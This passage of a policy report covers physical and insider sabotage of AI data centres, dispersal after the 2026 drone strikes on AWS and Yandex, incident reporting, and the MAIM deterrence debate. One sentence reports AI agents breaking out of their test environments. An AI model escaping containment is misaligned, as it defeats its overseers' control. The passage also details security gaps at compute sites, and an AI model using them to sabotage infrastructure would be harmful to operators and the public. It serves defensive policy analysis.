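Abilene may have such an overlap. Converge Digest reports that Crusoe has a 1.2-gigawatt campus there for Oracle and a separate 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft, and that it makes its own prefabricated electrical components. If both campuses use the same components, a defect could affect two competing cloud companies. Whether one Crusoe employee could enter both campuses depends on how Crusoe issues its badges.

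An attack on a supplier outside the site can also affect the site itself. Lee reports that a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German firm that supplies power equipment to data centres, affected power and operations at one data centre. Lee does not explain how, so the case shows that suppliers need a row in the table but is little help in estimating how much damage to expect.

### What falls between the contracts

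Suppose that 40 accelerators at a site like Abilene overheat and fail in one night. The building operator has the pump and coolant readings, the cluster operator has the accelerators' error messages, and the tenant knows which job was running. A week later the repair contractor knows which parts it replaced, and months later the chip designer may know what was wrong inside them. Each company could reasonably conclude from its own records that the fault was minor. Somebody has to combine the records to find out whether a person turned off a pump, and often no contract assigns that task to anyone.

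A machine can also go missing without anyone noticing. For example, an operator sends a faulty node to a contractor for repair and marks it "with contractor". The contractor finds it beyond repair, sends it to the server maker for credit and closes the work order. If the node never arrives, the operator still expects it back, the contractor has proof of dispatch and the server maker may not know that it was coming. The owner may not learn of the loss until the next full count.

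New accelerators can also go missing before they reach an operator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months more. During that time, the buyer's accounts may include machines that its operations staff have never seen.

### Who owns most of the accelerators

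Many companies are involved at a single site, but ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that the companies that develop the best-known models are often tenants.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the machines |
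|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

These five developers together probably had less than half of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI. The rest was used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers. The roles also overlap, since SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business.

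The concentration makes reporting easier, since failure records from five companies would cover most of the world's accelerators. But an intruder with fleet-wide rights at one of those companies could also reach a large share of the world's accelerators. The ownership figures are only a rough guide to how many. Epoch assigns owners informally, attributes rented machines to the cloud company and may attribute to a single firm machines it owns jointly with investors. It does not record who has access badges or administrator accounts.

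### Controls that fit the gaps

Under two-person access, nobody opens a node or enters a sensitive room alone. The pair should come from different employers where possible, such as the repair contractor and the operator, because colleagues may find it easier to cover for each other. The rule can also apply to remote work by requiring a second person, using a separate account, to approve any command that affects the whole fleet. Having two people at every repair would be expensive at a site that does dozens a day, so the operator can limit the rule to firmware releases, cooling controls and the removal of accelerators from the building, where one person could do the most harm.

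Separating repair from record-keeping stops an insider from both breaking a machine and closing its repair record. The technician replaces the part and reports the fault. A second person, who has no access to the racks, matches the serial number of the removed part to the inventory before closing the record. The technician's account of the cause could still be false, so someone else should test a sample of the removed parts.

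Contracts can deal with the gaps between companies. Each one should state who is responsible for a machine at every handover, how soon a company must report a loss or unexplained damage, and who receives the report. The report should list serial numbers, and the company should keep the parts and logs until the others have examined them. Contracts with subcontractors have to include the same duties, because a tenant may have a contract with the operator but none with the repair firm, and so no right to ask the firm for information. For some of these rules, the parties could use published standards that Lee lists, including NIST's SP 800-53 on security and privacy controls.

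### Sharing warnings between companies

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. This lets a company warn competitors that use the same equipment, which a contract does not do. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that government departments were circulating a draft plan for this AI-ISAC, and that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, had no date for its creation. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue".

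The AI-ISAC would be the first information-sharing centre built around a technology instead of an industry. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for using existing centres instead in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an institutional interest in that conclusion, but existing centres do already have members and working procedures. For hardware sabotage, a new centre would be worth the effort if it included building operators and repair firms as well as AI developers.

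Other channels have opened in the meantime. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes a group in which AI developers and essential services exchange information about software flaws that AI models find. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary government clearinghouse that checks reports of such flaws, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes. Either channel would suit a report of a flaw in server-management firmware, but not a report of an unexplained run of dead accelerators, because nobody would yet know whether a flaw had caused the failures.

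The legal basis for sharing is also insecure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange threat information. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps this protection in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It is also unclear who would coordinate the work. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussion of the president's new task force has left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and that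 experts think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

A company that discovers sabotage has reasons to keep quiet, since customers may leave and lenders may ask questions. Recent cases suggest that AI companies do delay bad news. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed several cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Some of the same companies would have to decide whether to disclose a sabotaged cluster, though these earlier cases did not involve destroyed hardware.

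In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would generally give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, but its reporting duties have not yet begun. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, private companies can report voluntarily on a new form that includes a question about whether an insider was involved.

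Industry objects to the cost of compliance, the breadth of the proposed rule and its overlap with other federal reporting duties. Companies may also investigate less if every finding could lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to avoid this by creating a board to investigate major cyber incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no power to enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings.

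CIRCIA would cover only some hardware sabotage. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will cover 16 sectors, including information technology, but exempt many small businesses, which could include repair contractors. A remote command that disabled a thousand accelerators would probably count as a substantial incident, while the theft of a few servers might not. The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when a company believes an incident has happened, so an operator that mistakes sabotage for wear would not report it.

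A narrower duty could avoid that problem by requiring operators to report whenever more than a set share of a site's accelerators failed or went missing within a week, whatever the suspected cause. The threshold would have to be well above the baseline failure rate, or the authority would receive a report from every large site every week.

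## Judging what spreading over several sites protects

Spreading machines over several sites protects them against events that affect only one site, as most fires, floods and equipment failures do. Cloud companies have long relied on this. They divide each region they serve into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres that should fail separately. This separation did not contain the loss when Iranian drones damaged two of Amazon's cloud regions over two days in March 2026, in what was apparently the first military attack on a data centre of one of the largest cloud companies.

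### The strikes of 1 March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at first reported only that "objects" had caused "fire and sparks" at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates on Sunday 1 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. On Monday it reported that a zone in Bahrain had gone offline. AWS took nearly 36 hours from its first report of disruption to confirm that drones were the cause, according to The Stack.

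That notice described two facilities in the UAE as "directly struck" and a third, in Bahrain, as damaged by a nearby drone strike. AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Two of the UAE region's three zones were down. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted roughly 60 AWS services. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and gave Amazon's support for the US military as its reason.

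Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarizes, in Czech, an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. According to the document, a direct hit on one building caused "significant structural damage", put 14 racks out of operation and affected five others. Water from the firefighting got in, and the cooling failed. The document describes the hit on the second building as indirect, with a small fire, although the public notice called both hits direct. A third building had only local network trouble.

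AWS's forecasts worsened over the following months. On 3 March it expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and on 30 April it still expected it to take several more months. The attacks also continued. Disruption to a second Bahrain zone in April took the whole region offline, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) describes.

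On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one particular UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, which the notice also called "affected", so by then all three had been hit. AWS promised updates on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. On 26 October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still cited the September notice as the latest update on recovery.

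### What is known about the accelerators

All these notices concern cloud services, so the "resources" that AWS cannot restore are things customers rent, such as virtual machines and databases. The description would fit whether the server behind them burned, got wet or sits intact in an unsafe building. The published reports give no figure for accelerators. The only count of hardware is the 19 racks in the internal document, and 14 of those belonged to EC2, a service that rents out many kinds of machine. If every rack had held 32 accelerators, the total would be about 600, but nothing in the reports suggests that any of them did.

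The October strikes on the Russian company Yandex show that a site outage does not necessarily mean a loss of accelerators. Two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers were at Sasovo, where a fire shut down the whole site on 8 October. Reuters' *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex declined to say whether the attack had affected them. After the strike on Vladimir, which housed the third, UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cited an estimate that all three might be out of service. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that Yandex announced on 26 October that none had been damaged and that it had moved them all.

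Yandex has good reason to play down its losses, and no outsider appears to have checked the machines. The claim is still plausible, because a fire can stop a site without reaching every hall. Some equipment certainly did not survive. In November, Yandex blamed "critical damage to equipment" for part of its failure to recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The statement does not give the number of servers damaged, and the loss of storage is weak evidence of damage to accelerators in another hall.

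### Why three zones did not fail separately

Suppose that a region has three zones, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is the chance of exactly two plus the chance of all three:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

That is about three times in 10,000 years. Losing two zones matters because many cloud services keep copies of their data in three zones and need two of them to agree before accepting a change. These services can continue after losing one zone but not two.

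A regional event, such as a war or an earthquake, could disable all three zones at once. If its probability were 0.5% a year, the yearly chance of losing two or more zones would rise from 0.03% to about 0.53%, and the regional event would account for about 94% of that. Better generators that halved each zone's own chance of failure would reduce the total only to 0.51%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of war, but any regional risk much larger than 0.03% a year would make up most of the total, and improving the individual zones would do little to reduce it.

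*Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that all the zones in an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of each other. Amazon keeps them this close so that a database can copy each change to another zone before confirming it to the user, with almost no delay. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each change would take longer if the zones were a thousand kilometres apart. The design therefore gives up protection against regional disasters in return for speed, which is a reasonable choice when the threat is a broken generator but leaves too little protection in a war. AWS acknowledged in September that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a notice quoted by Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

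The same war affected two regions, even though regions are meant to provide the wider separation. A customer who kept a copy in Bahrain in case the UAE region failed could have used it for a few weeks, until Bahrain failed too. 404 Media reported that AWS advised customers in March to recover in another region, "ideally in Europe".

Distance gives less protection when the attacker chooses the targets. Yandex's three sites were in different parts of Russia, too far apart for one fire or flood to reach them all, but Ukraine hit all three in four days. An attack on one site is a sign that the company's other sites are in danger, and the independence calculation does not account for this. With three zones at 1% each, at least one zone is disabled in about 3% of years. If one in five of those events began a campaign that disabled a second zone, the chance of losing two would be about 0.6% a year,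 20 times the independent figure.

### Questions that test the separation

An auditor needs more than an operator's list of sites to find out whether they can fail together, because the list shows only that they have different addresses.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the sites? | Coordinates, and maps of floods, earthquakes and conflict | One event could reach both |
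| Do they share a power supply? | Substation and fuel supplier for each site | Both depend on one substation or gas pipeline |
| Do they share network routes? | Cable maps from the carriers | Two carriers use the same trench |
| Which governments have authority over them? | Operating permits and chip licences | One decision could stop or starve every site |
| Where does the control software run? | A test with one site disconnected | The other site cannot start jobs alone |
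| Is there spare capacity elsewhere? | Number of free accelerators, and the contract reserving them | Other customers can claim the same machines |
| May the data move? | Tenants' contracts and the law that covers their data | Data must stay in a country with only one region |

One event can affect neighbouring sites even if their equipment is separate. Yandex had opened a second complex at Vladimir in March 2026 for a different availability zone, with its own power and cooling. SecurityLab's *Третий ЦОД за четыре дня* (2026) points out that the two complexes are close together, so one event could affect both. After the earlier strikes, Yandex had advised customers to move their work between its zones. When the first complex shut down, no damage to the second had been confirmed, but Yandex called the remaining configuration unstable and advised customers to use any other recovery plan they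 had.

Control software is harder to judge from documents, so the table specifies a test. Alexander Savitsky, who runs a dating app with 8,000 users, told Reuters that his company could not reach its backup database because it was also in Yandex Cloud. He got an error message when he tried to restore the app elsewhere, and he had no way to access his data, though it may have been intact.

Sites that are far apart can still depend on the same government for their chips. Under a US rule published in July 2026, the UAE companies G42 and Core42 can buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to the US government, and the rule does not define how a company would qualify as one. G42 could build at ten sites across the UAE and still depend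 on a single US government decision for all its replacement chips.

Chan lists three AWS regions in the Middle East, one each in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. A bank required by law to keep its data in the UAE would have had no second AWS region to move to, and would have needed another provider or its own machines. A tenant should agree with its regulator in advance on whether it can move data abroad during an outage, since getting permission after the outage starts may take too long.

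### Work that can move

Inference, which is running a finished model to answer users, is fairly easy to move between sites. Each site can hold a full copy of the model, and when one fails, the operator redirects requests to the others, as ordinary online services already do. Careem, a Middle Eastern services platform that depended on the damaged UAE region, moved to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. An AI company could do the same if it had a copy of the model elsewhere and enough free accelerators to run it.

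If an operator has N sites of equal size and can move all the work between them, it has to leave 1/N of its total capacity free to absorb the loss of one site. To absorb the loss of k sites, it has to leave k/N free.

| Equal sites | Capacity to keep free for the loss of one | For the loss of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Not possible |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |

Dispersal saves money here because ten sites need a much smaller reserve than two sites do. The reserve has to be separate from the spare machines that cover ordinary failures, or it may already be in use when a site goes down.

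Yandex seems to have had enough capacity to withstand the loss of one site but not three. UA.News reports that a source familiar with Yandex's systems told The Bell, a Russian publication, that losing one data centre need not be critical, but losing two causes serious problems and losing three could endanger core services. After the first two strikes, Yandex began allocating computing power and disk space by hand, gave priority to companies whose critical applications were still down, and arranged for three rival cloud firms to take customers. Such agreements are worth making before an attack, while rivals still have machines available and no reason to raise the price.

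### Training across sites

A training run is harder to move, because in ordinary (synchronous) training the accelerators exchange results at every step. If the run is split between two sites, those exchanges must travel a long distance, and losing either site stops the run. Splitting it this way therefore makes it less secure. If each site has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that the run is stopped rises from 1% to about 2%.

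The exchange also needs a very fast connection. If a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and each site sends the other a two-byte correction for every parameter, each site sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. SecurityLab gives the capacity of the link between Yandex's two neighbouring zones at Vladimir as 25.6 terabits a second, which would carry the corrections in about 0.6 seconds. A more ordinary long-distance link of 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds. If the calculation takes ten seconds a step and the sites wait for each exchange to finish, the fast link lengthens training by about 6%, while the ordinary link makes it 17 times as long.

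A company with enough fibre can spread a training run over several sites despite the drawbacks. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training its largest model synchronously across several data centres, over the company's own network.

The alternative is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then combine their changes and all continue from the combined version. With eight groups, the method performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, an exchange every 500 steps over the ordinary link would add 160 seconds to 5,000 seconds of calculation, or about 3%.

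DiLoCo's first tests used models of at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 nodes across three continents. The company reported that the machines spent about 83% of their time computing when they were spread worldwide, and 96% when they were all in the United States. Nodes could join and leave during the run, which is useful to a defender because the other sites can continue when one disappears. The run shows that the method works over long distances, but 14 nodes have only about 112 accelerators in total, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform with tens of thousands at each site.

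An operator can also avoid the problem by giving each site its own training jobs. Yandex's three supercomputers are apparently independent of one another and can be in different places, according to a Forbes Russia source cited by Meduza. Losing one would then stop only the jobs on that machine. But no single job can use all three, which a company training its largest possible model may not accept.

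### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure can undo. If a run saves one every hour and fails at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average and an hour at most. On 10,000 accelerators, the average loss is 5,000 accelerator-hours.

If the same failure destroys all 10,000 accelerators and replacements take six months, the operator loses about 44 million accelerator-hours of computing, nearly 9,000 times as much as the unsaved work. Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes would reduce the amount of unsaved work but wouldn't recover any of that computing time, because a checkpoint preserves only the partly trained model, not the hardware needed to finish training it.

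The copy also has to be at another site, because a checkpoint stored beside the accelerators can be destroyed with them. An operator could send a copy abroad every hour over a connection far too slow for synchronous training. In a common set-up, a checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per parameter, because it includes the running averages that training uses as well as the model itself. For a trillion parameters that makes 14 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits a second can carry in about 19 minutes.

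Many customers had made no such copies of their ordinary data. Those who had turned on automated backups lost nothing, according to a Yandex press release cited in The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines. This default protects customers who never thought about backups, but the company that runs the backups may also lose several sites at once, so an important checkpoint needs a copy with someone else.

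### How long replacement takes

A company can restore its services long before it replaces its hardware. By 29 October, less than three weeks after the last strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). An industry source told Kommersant that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months, and other companies in the market thought it nearly impossible to get a significant volume of servers before the end of 2026, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). A report that a company is "back online" is therefore weak evidence of how much capacity it has recovered.

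The six-month estimate comes from one unnamed source and covers equipment in general. Yandex may wait longer for AI hardware because Russia has limited access to advanced chips. A supercomputer specialist told the outlet T-Invariant that the obstacles were funding and a worldwide backlog for chips and other components. For another operator, the delivery date in a signed contract is better evidence than any general estimate.

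Accelerators can't be used until the building is ready. Workers have to make the structure safe, dry it out, and repair the power and cooling before anyone can install new servers, and the slowest of these jobs determines when the site reopens. After the March strikes, Amazon had to wait for permission to restore power safely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment, according to Centrum.cz. Further attacks interrupted the repairs, so anyone estimating the reopening date the day after a strike has to assume that no more will follow.

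Accelerators that survive an attack need a site where they can run. Yandex had moved its supercomputers by 26 October but had not yet brought them back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). A spare hall with power and cooling already connected could have shortened that interruption. Such a hall would cost far less than a duplicate set of accelerators, but it would help only if the originals survived.

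### More sites to guard

Each additional site reduces what one attack can destroy but adds another place to defend. If each site is as safe as a single large one would be, the expected share lost stays the same, as with extra hardware families, while the chance of losing something rises. But spreading out may make each site less safe. An operator that divides a fixed security budget evenly among ten sites has a tenth as much for each, and the weakest may become easy to enter. The problem is greatest for defences that cost about as much at a small site as at a large one, such as radar, a night shift of guards or a team that can shoot down drones.

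The UAE may replace its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of data centres across the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by EnterpriseAM. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, officials have also hinted at building underground, which would cost more but could protect the machines from drones. A network would make it harder to destroy all 5 gigawatts in one night. It would offer less protection against a long campaign, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard has already published a list of 18 companies, including G42, as possible targets.

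Yandex is also moving to a more distributed model, and has opened a new availability zone without disclosing its location. Secrecy may help for a while, but Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that data centres are massive and hard to hide, and hundreds of builders, technicians and suppliers will know the address.

The value of dispersal depends on the attacker. Arsonists with one can of petrol can damage one site, so splitting the machines among five sites saves most of them. A state with hundreds of drones may reach all five, but it has to spend more and take longer, and the operator can use the extra time to move work and copy data. Dispersal doesn't hinder an insider who can send a command to every site at once. To guard against that, the operator needs separate administrator accounts and control systems for each site, which also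 means more accounts to watch.

More sites also mean more technicians with access, more storerooms and more accelerators in transit. A machine can go missing during any transfer, and an emergency move like Yandex's leaves little time for paperwork. An operator evacuating a site should record every accelerator's serial number when it leaves and when it arrives, because it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether a missing machine was destroyed in a fire or disappeared in transit.

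## Judging whether sabotage could stop a national AI programme

A state that attacks a rival's data centres may want to keep the rival from ever building a certain kind of AI, rather than just disrupt its work for a few months. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that powerful states can already disable each other's AI projects. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

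### The case for staying vulnerable

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A country that alone possessed it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on a promise never to use this power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example that American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected sabotage would hold back or negotiate.

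The fear could have this effect even if it proved wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that security officials may worry more about such dominance as AI improves, although whether AI could provide it remains deeply uncertain.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the possible attacks in order of severity, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities that threaten things other than AI. Starting with the mildest gives the other side a chance to stop. Their main example of a project that would justify an attack is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers.

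The threat works only while the projects remain vulnerable, so the theory includes measures to keep them vulnerable. Governments would discuss their red lines, meaning the developments that would provoke sabotage, and explain how their responses would escalate. They would avoid hardening AI projects in ways a rival might see as drastic, and would let others check their data centres through inspections and proof of where the chips are. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a government that favours the scheme could also build data centres far from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

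A private operator's customers and lenders want machines that are hard to sabotage, so the operator is unlikely to leave a weakness open for the sake of international stability unless a government requires it to.

### Knowing when to act

AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Its rivals may not see the work, or may see the data centre but not know how capable its AI has become.

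Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This is a fair answer to the demand for a precise line, but it does less to solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing, because progress inside an AI company is harder to see than the damage from a cyberattack on a power grid.

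David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, considers the argument circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspection rights, but without inspections a government cannot tell when to carry out the threat. He also thinks an intelligence recursion is too late a trigger, since it might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections. If they are wrong, earlier red lines would be needed, and Abecassis suggests basing them on chip manufacturing or on the concentration of computing in data centres. Outsiders could monitor those more easily, but such lines would hold back all advanced AI, including projects that threaten nobody.

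### Whether the victim must know who did it

Wildeford and Delaney object that sabotage under MAIM would be hard to attribute, because AI could help an attacker imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses two kinds of deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so the victim has to know who attacked. Sabotage under MAIM happens before the event it is meant to prevent, and a project that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it doesn't know who the saboteur would be.

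That reply works for the bare threat but not for the ladder. An early attack can only serve as a warning if the victim recognises it as an attack. If a few hundred accelerators fail and the operator blames a bad batch, the victim loses some computing time but receives no warning. The attacker might then try something more violent, believing that the victim had ignored the first warning. A government watching for sabotage could also mistake a run of ordinary failures for a rival's first attack, and a false accusation could start the escalation that the ladder is meant to control.

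### Whether the threat is believable

Even a state that knew when to strike might decide not to. China could hardly attack American data centres without risking war, and Wildeford and Delaney think its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear exchange. If American leaders expected China to hold back, they could treat its threat of sabotage as a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. A government that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. The defenders answer that the threat would still be useful, because the government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. This answer concedes a good deal, since it means the threat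 might slow a determined state without stopping it.

Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, or by punishment, which makes the opponent regret the action even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. MIRI's analysis concludes that sabotage would probably only delay the project, so a state that believed its survival was at stake would also need to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks would bring back the danger of general war.

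Delaney roughly estimates the chance that sabotage would slow AI, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the target, using his own judgement for three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will act if it expects this, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down if China acts. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by at least six months. But he counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the first two steps are enough for that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance of a delay that also ends in American restraint.

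### Moving the work out of reach

Today's largest AI projects need huge data centres, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms, better chips and training across many sites will eventually make such centres unnecessary for going beyond the current frontier. If they are right, sabotaging these centres would only delay a national AI programme.

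How soon that happens depends partly on what rivals fear. If they fear AI reaching a fixed level of ability, each gain in efficiency lets a smaller and less conspicuous site reach that level. If they fear falling behind, size still matters, because a country with a hundred times the computing power can use the same improved algorithms on a larger scale. A comment posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article defending MAIM takes the second view, that the danger lies in the gap between countries. The experiments in training across continents support the critics only weakly so far, because they used far fewer accelerators than a leading AI company does.

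A government could also harden its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large state-backed projects to improve their cyber and physical security, perhaps with AI that finds and fixes software flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival would have only missiles left, with no milder steps that allowed time to negotiate first. It might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model was being trained there.

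Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large AI data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and that protecting a project takes money and effort away from developing the AI. The comment in defence of MAIM adds that states that preferred mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralised and unhardened, and to disclose how much they have. One state could also try to impose such terms by threatening to attack any large underground data centre that another began to build.

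These replies are convincing for the next few years, as long as leading projects remain large, but the proposal to keep them large by agreement is much weaker. A country would have to leave its most valuable machines exposed and trust that its rival was doing the same. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world of mutual sabotage stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and readily disrupt them. Security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists stealing a model but poor enough to let a foreign government interfere with it, which is a narrow range. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June 2026 of an AI arms control agreement.

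### Four aims an attacker might have

The two sides often disagree because they mean different things by success. An attacker's aim could be, in increasing order of difficulty, to delay one training run, destroy one site, reduce the whole country's capacity or prevent the country from recovering.

| Aim | Scale | Repetition | Does varied hardware obstruct it? | Do many operators? | Do dispersed sites? |
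|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay one training run | One job | After every restart | Rarely | Rarely | Only if each site can continue alone |
| Destroy one site | One site | Once may be enough | Only against a flaw in some of the machines | Only against an insider with limited access | No, but they limit what is lost |
| Reduce national capacity | Many sites in a short time | Again as new machines arrive | Yes, against remote attacks | Yes, against insiders and remote attacks | Yes, against every kind |
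| Prevent recovery | Most sites, and the supply of replacements | For as long as the aim lasts | Little, if the chips share a factory | Somewhat | Yes |

Delaying a training run is the easiest aim to achieve but the hardest to sustain. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint, so one interruption loses little time. If each interruption set the run back two days, an attacker would have to succeed about 90 times to delay it by six months, and the operator would start looking for the cause long before that. Tampering with the model could do more harm, even with every accelerator left undamaged. Delaney notes that if an attacker hid malicious code in a training run, or merely claimed to have done so, the developer might be unable to trust the finished model with military work.

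Destroying one site would remove a great deal of equipment but would rarely stop a national programme. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a site equivalent to a million H100s would have held about 5% of the world's capacity and a larger share of its own country's. The site's tenant would have to find other machines, as Wildeford and Delaney expect, and in a national emergency a government could take them from less urgent work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

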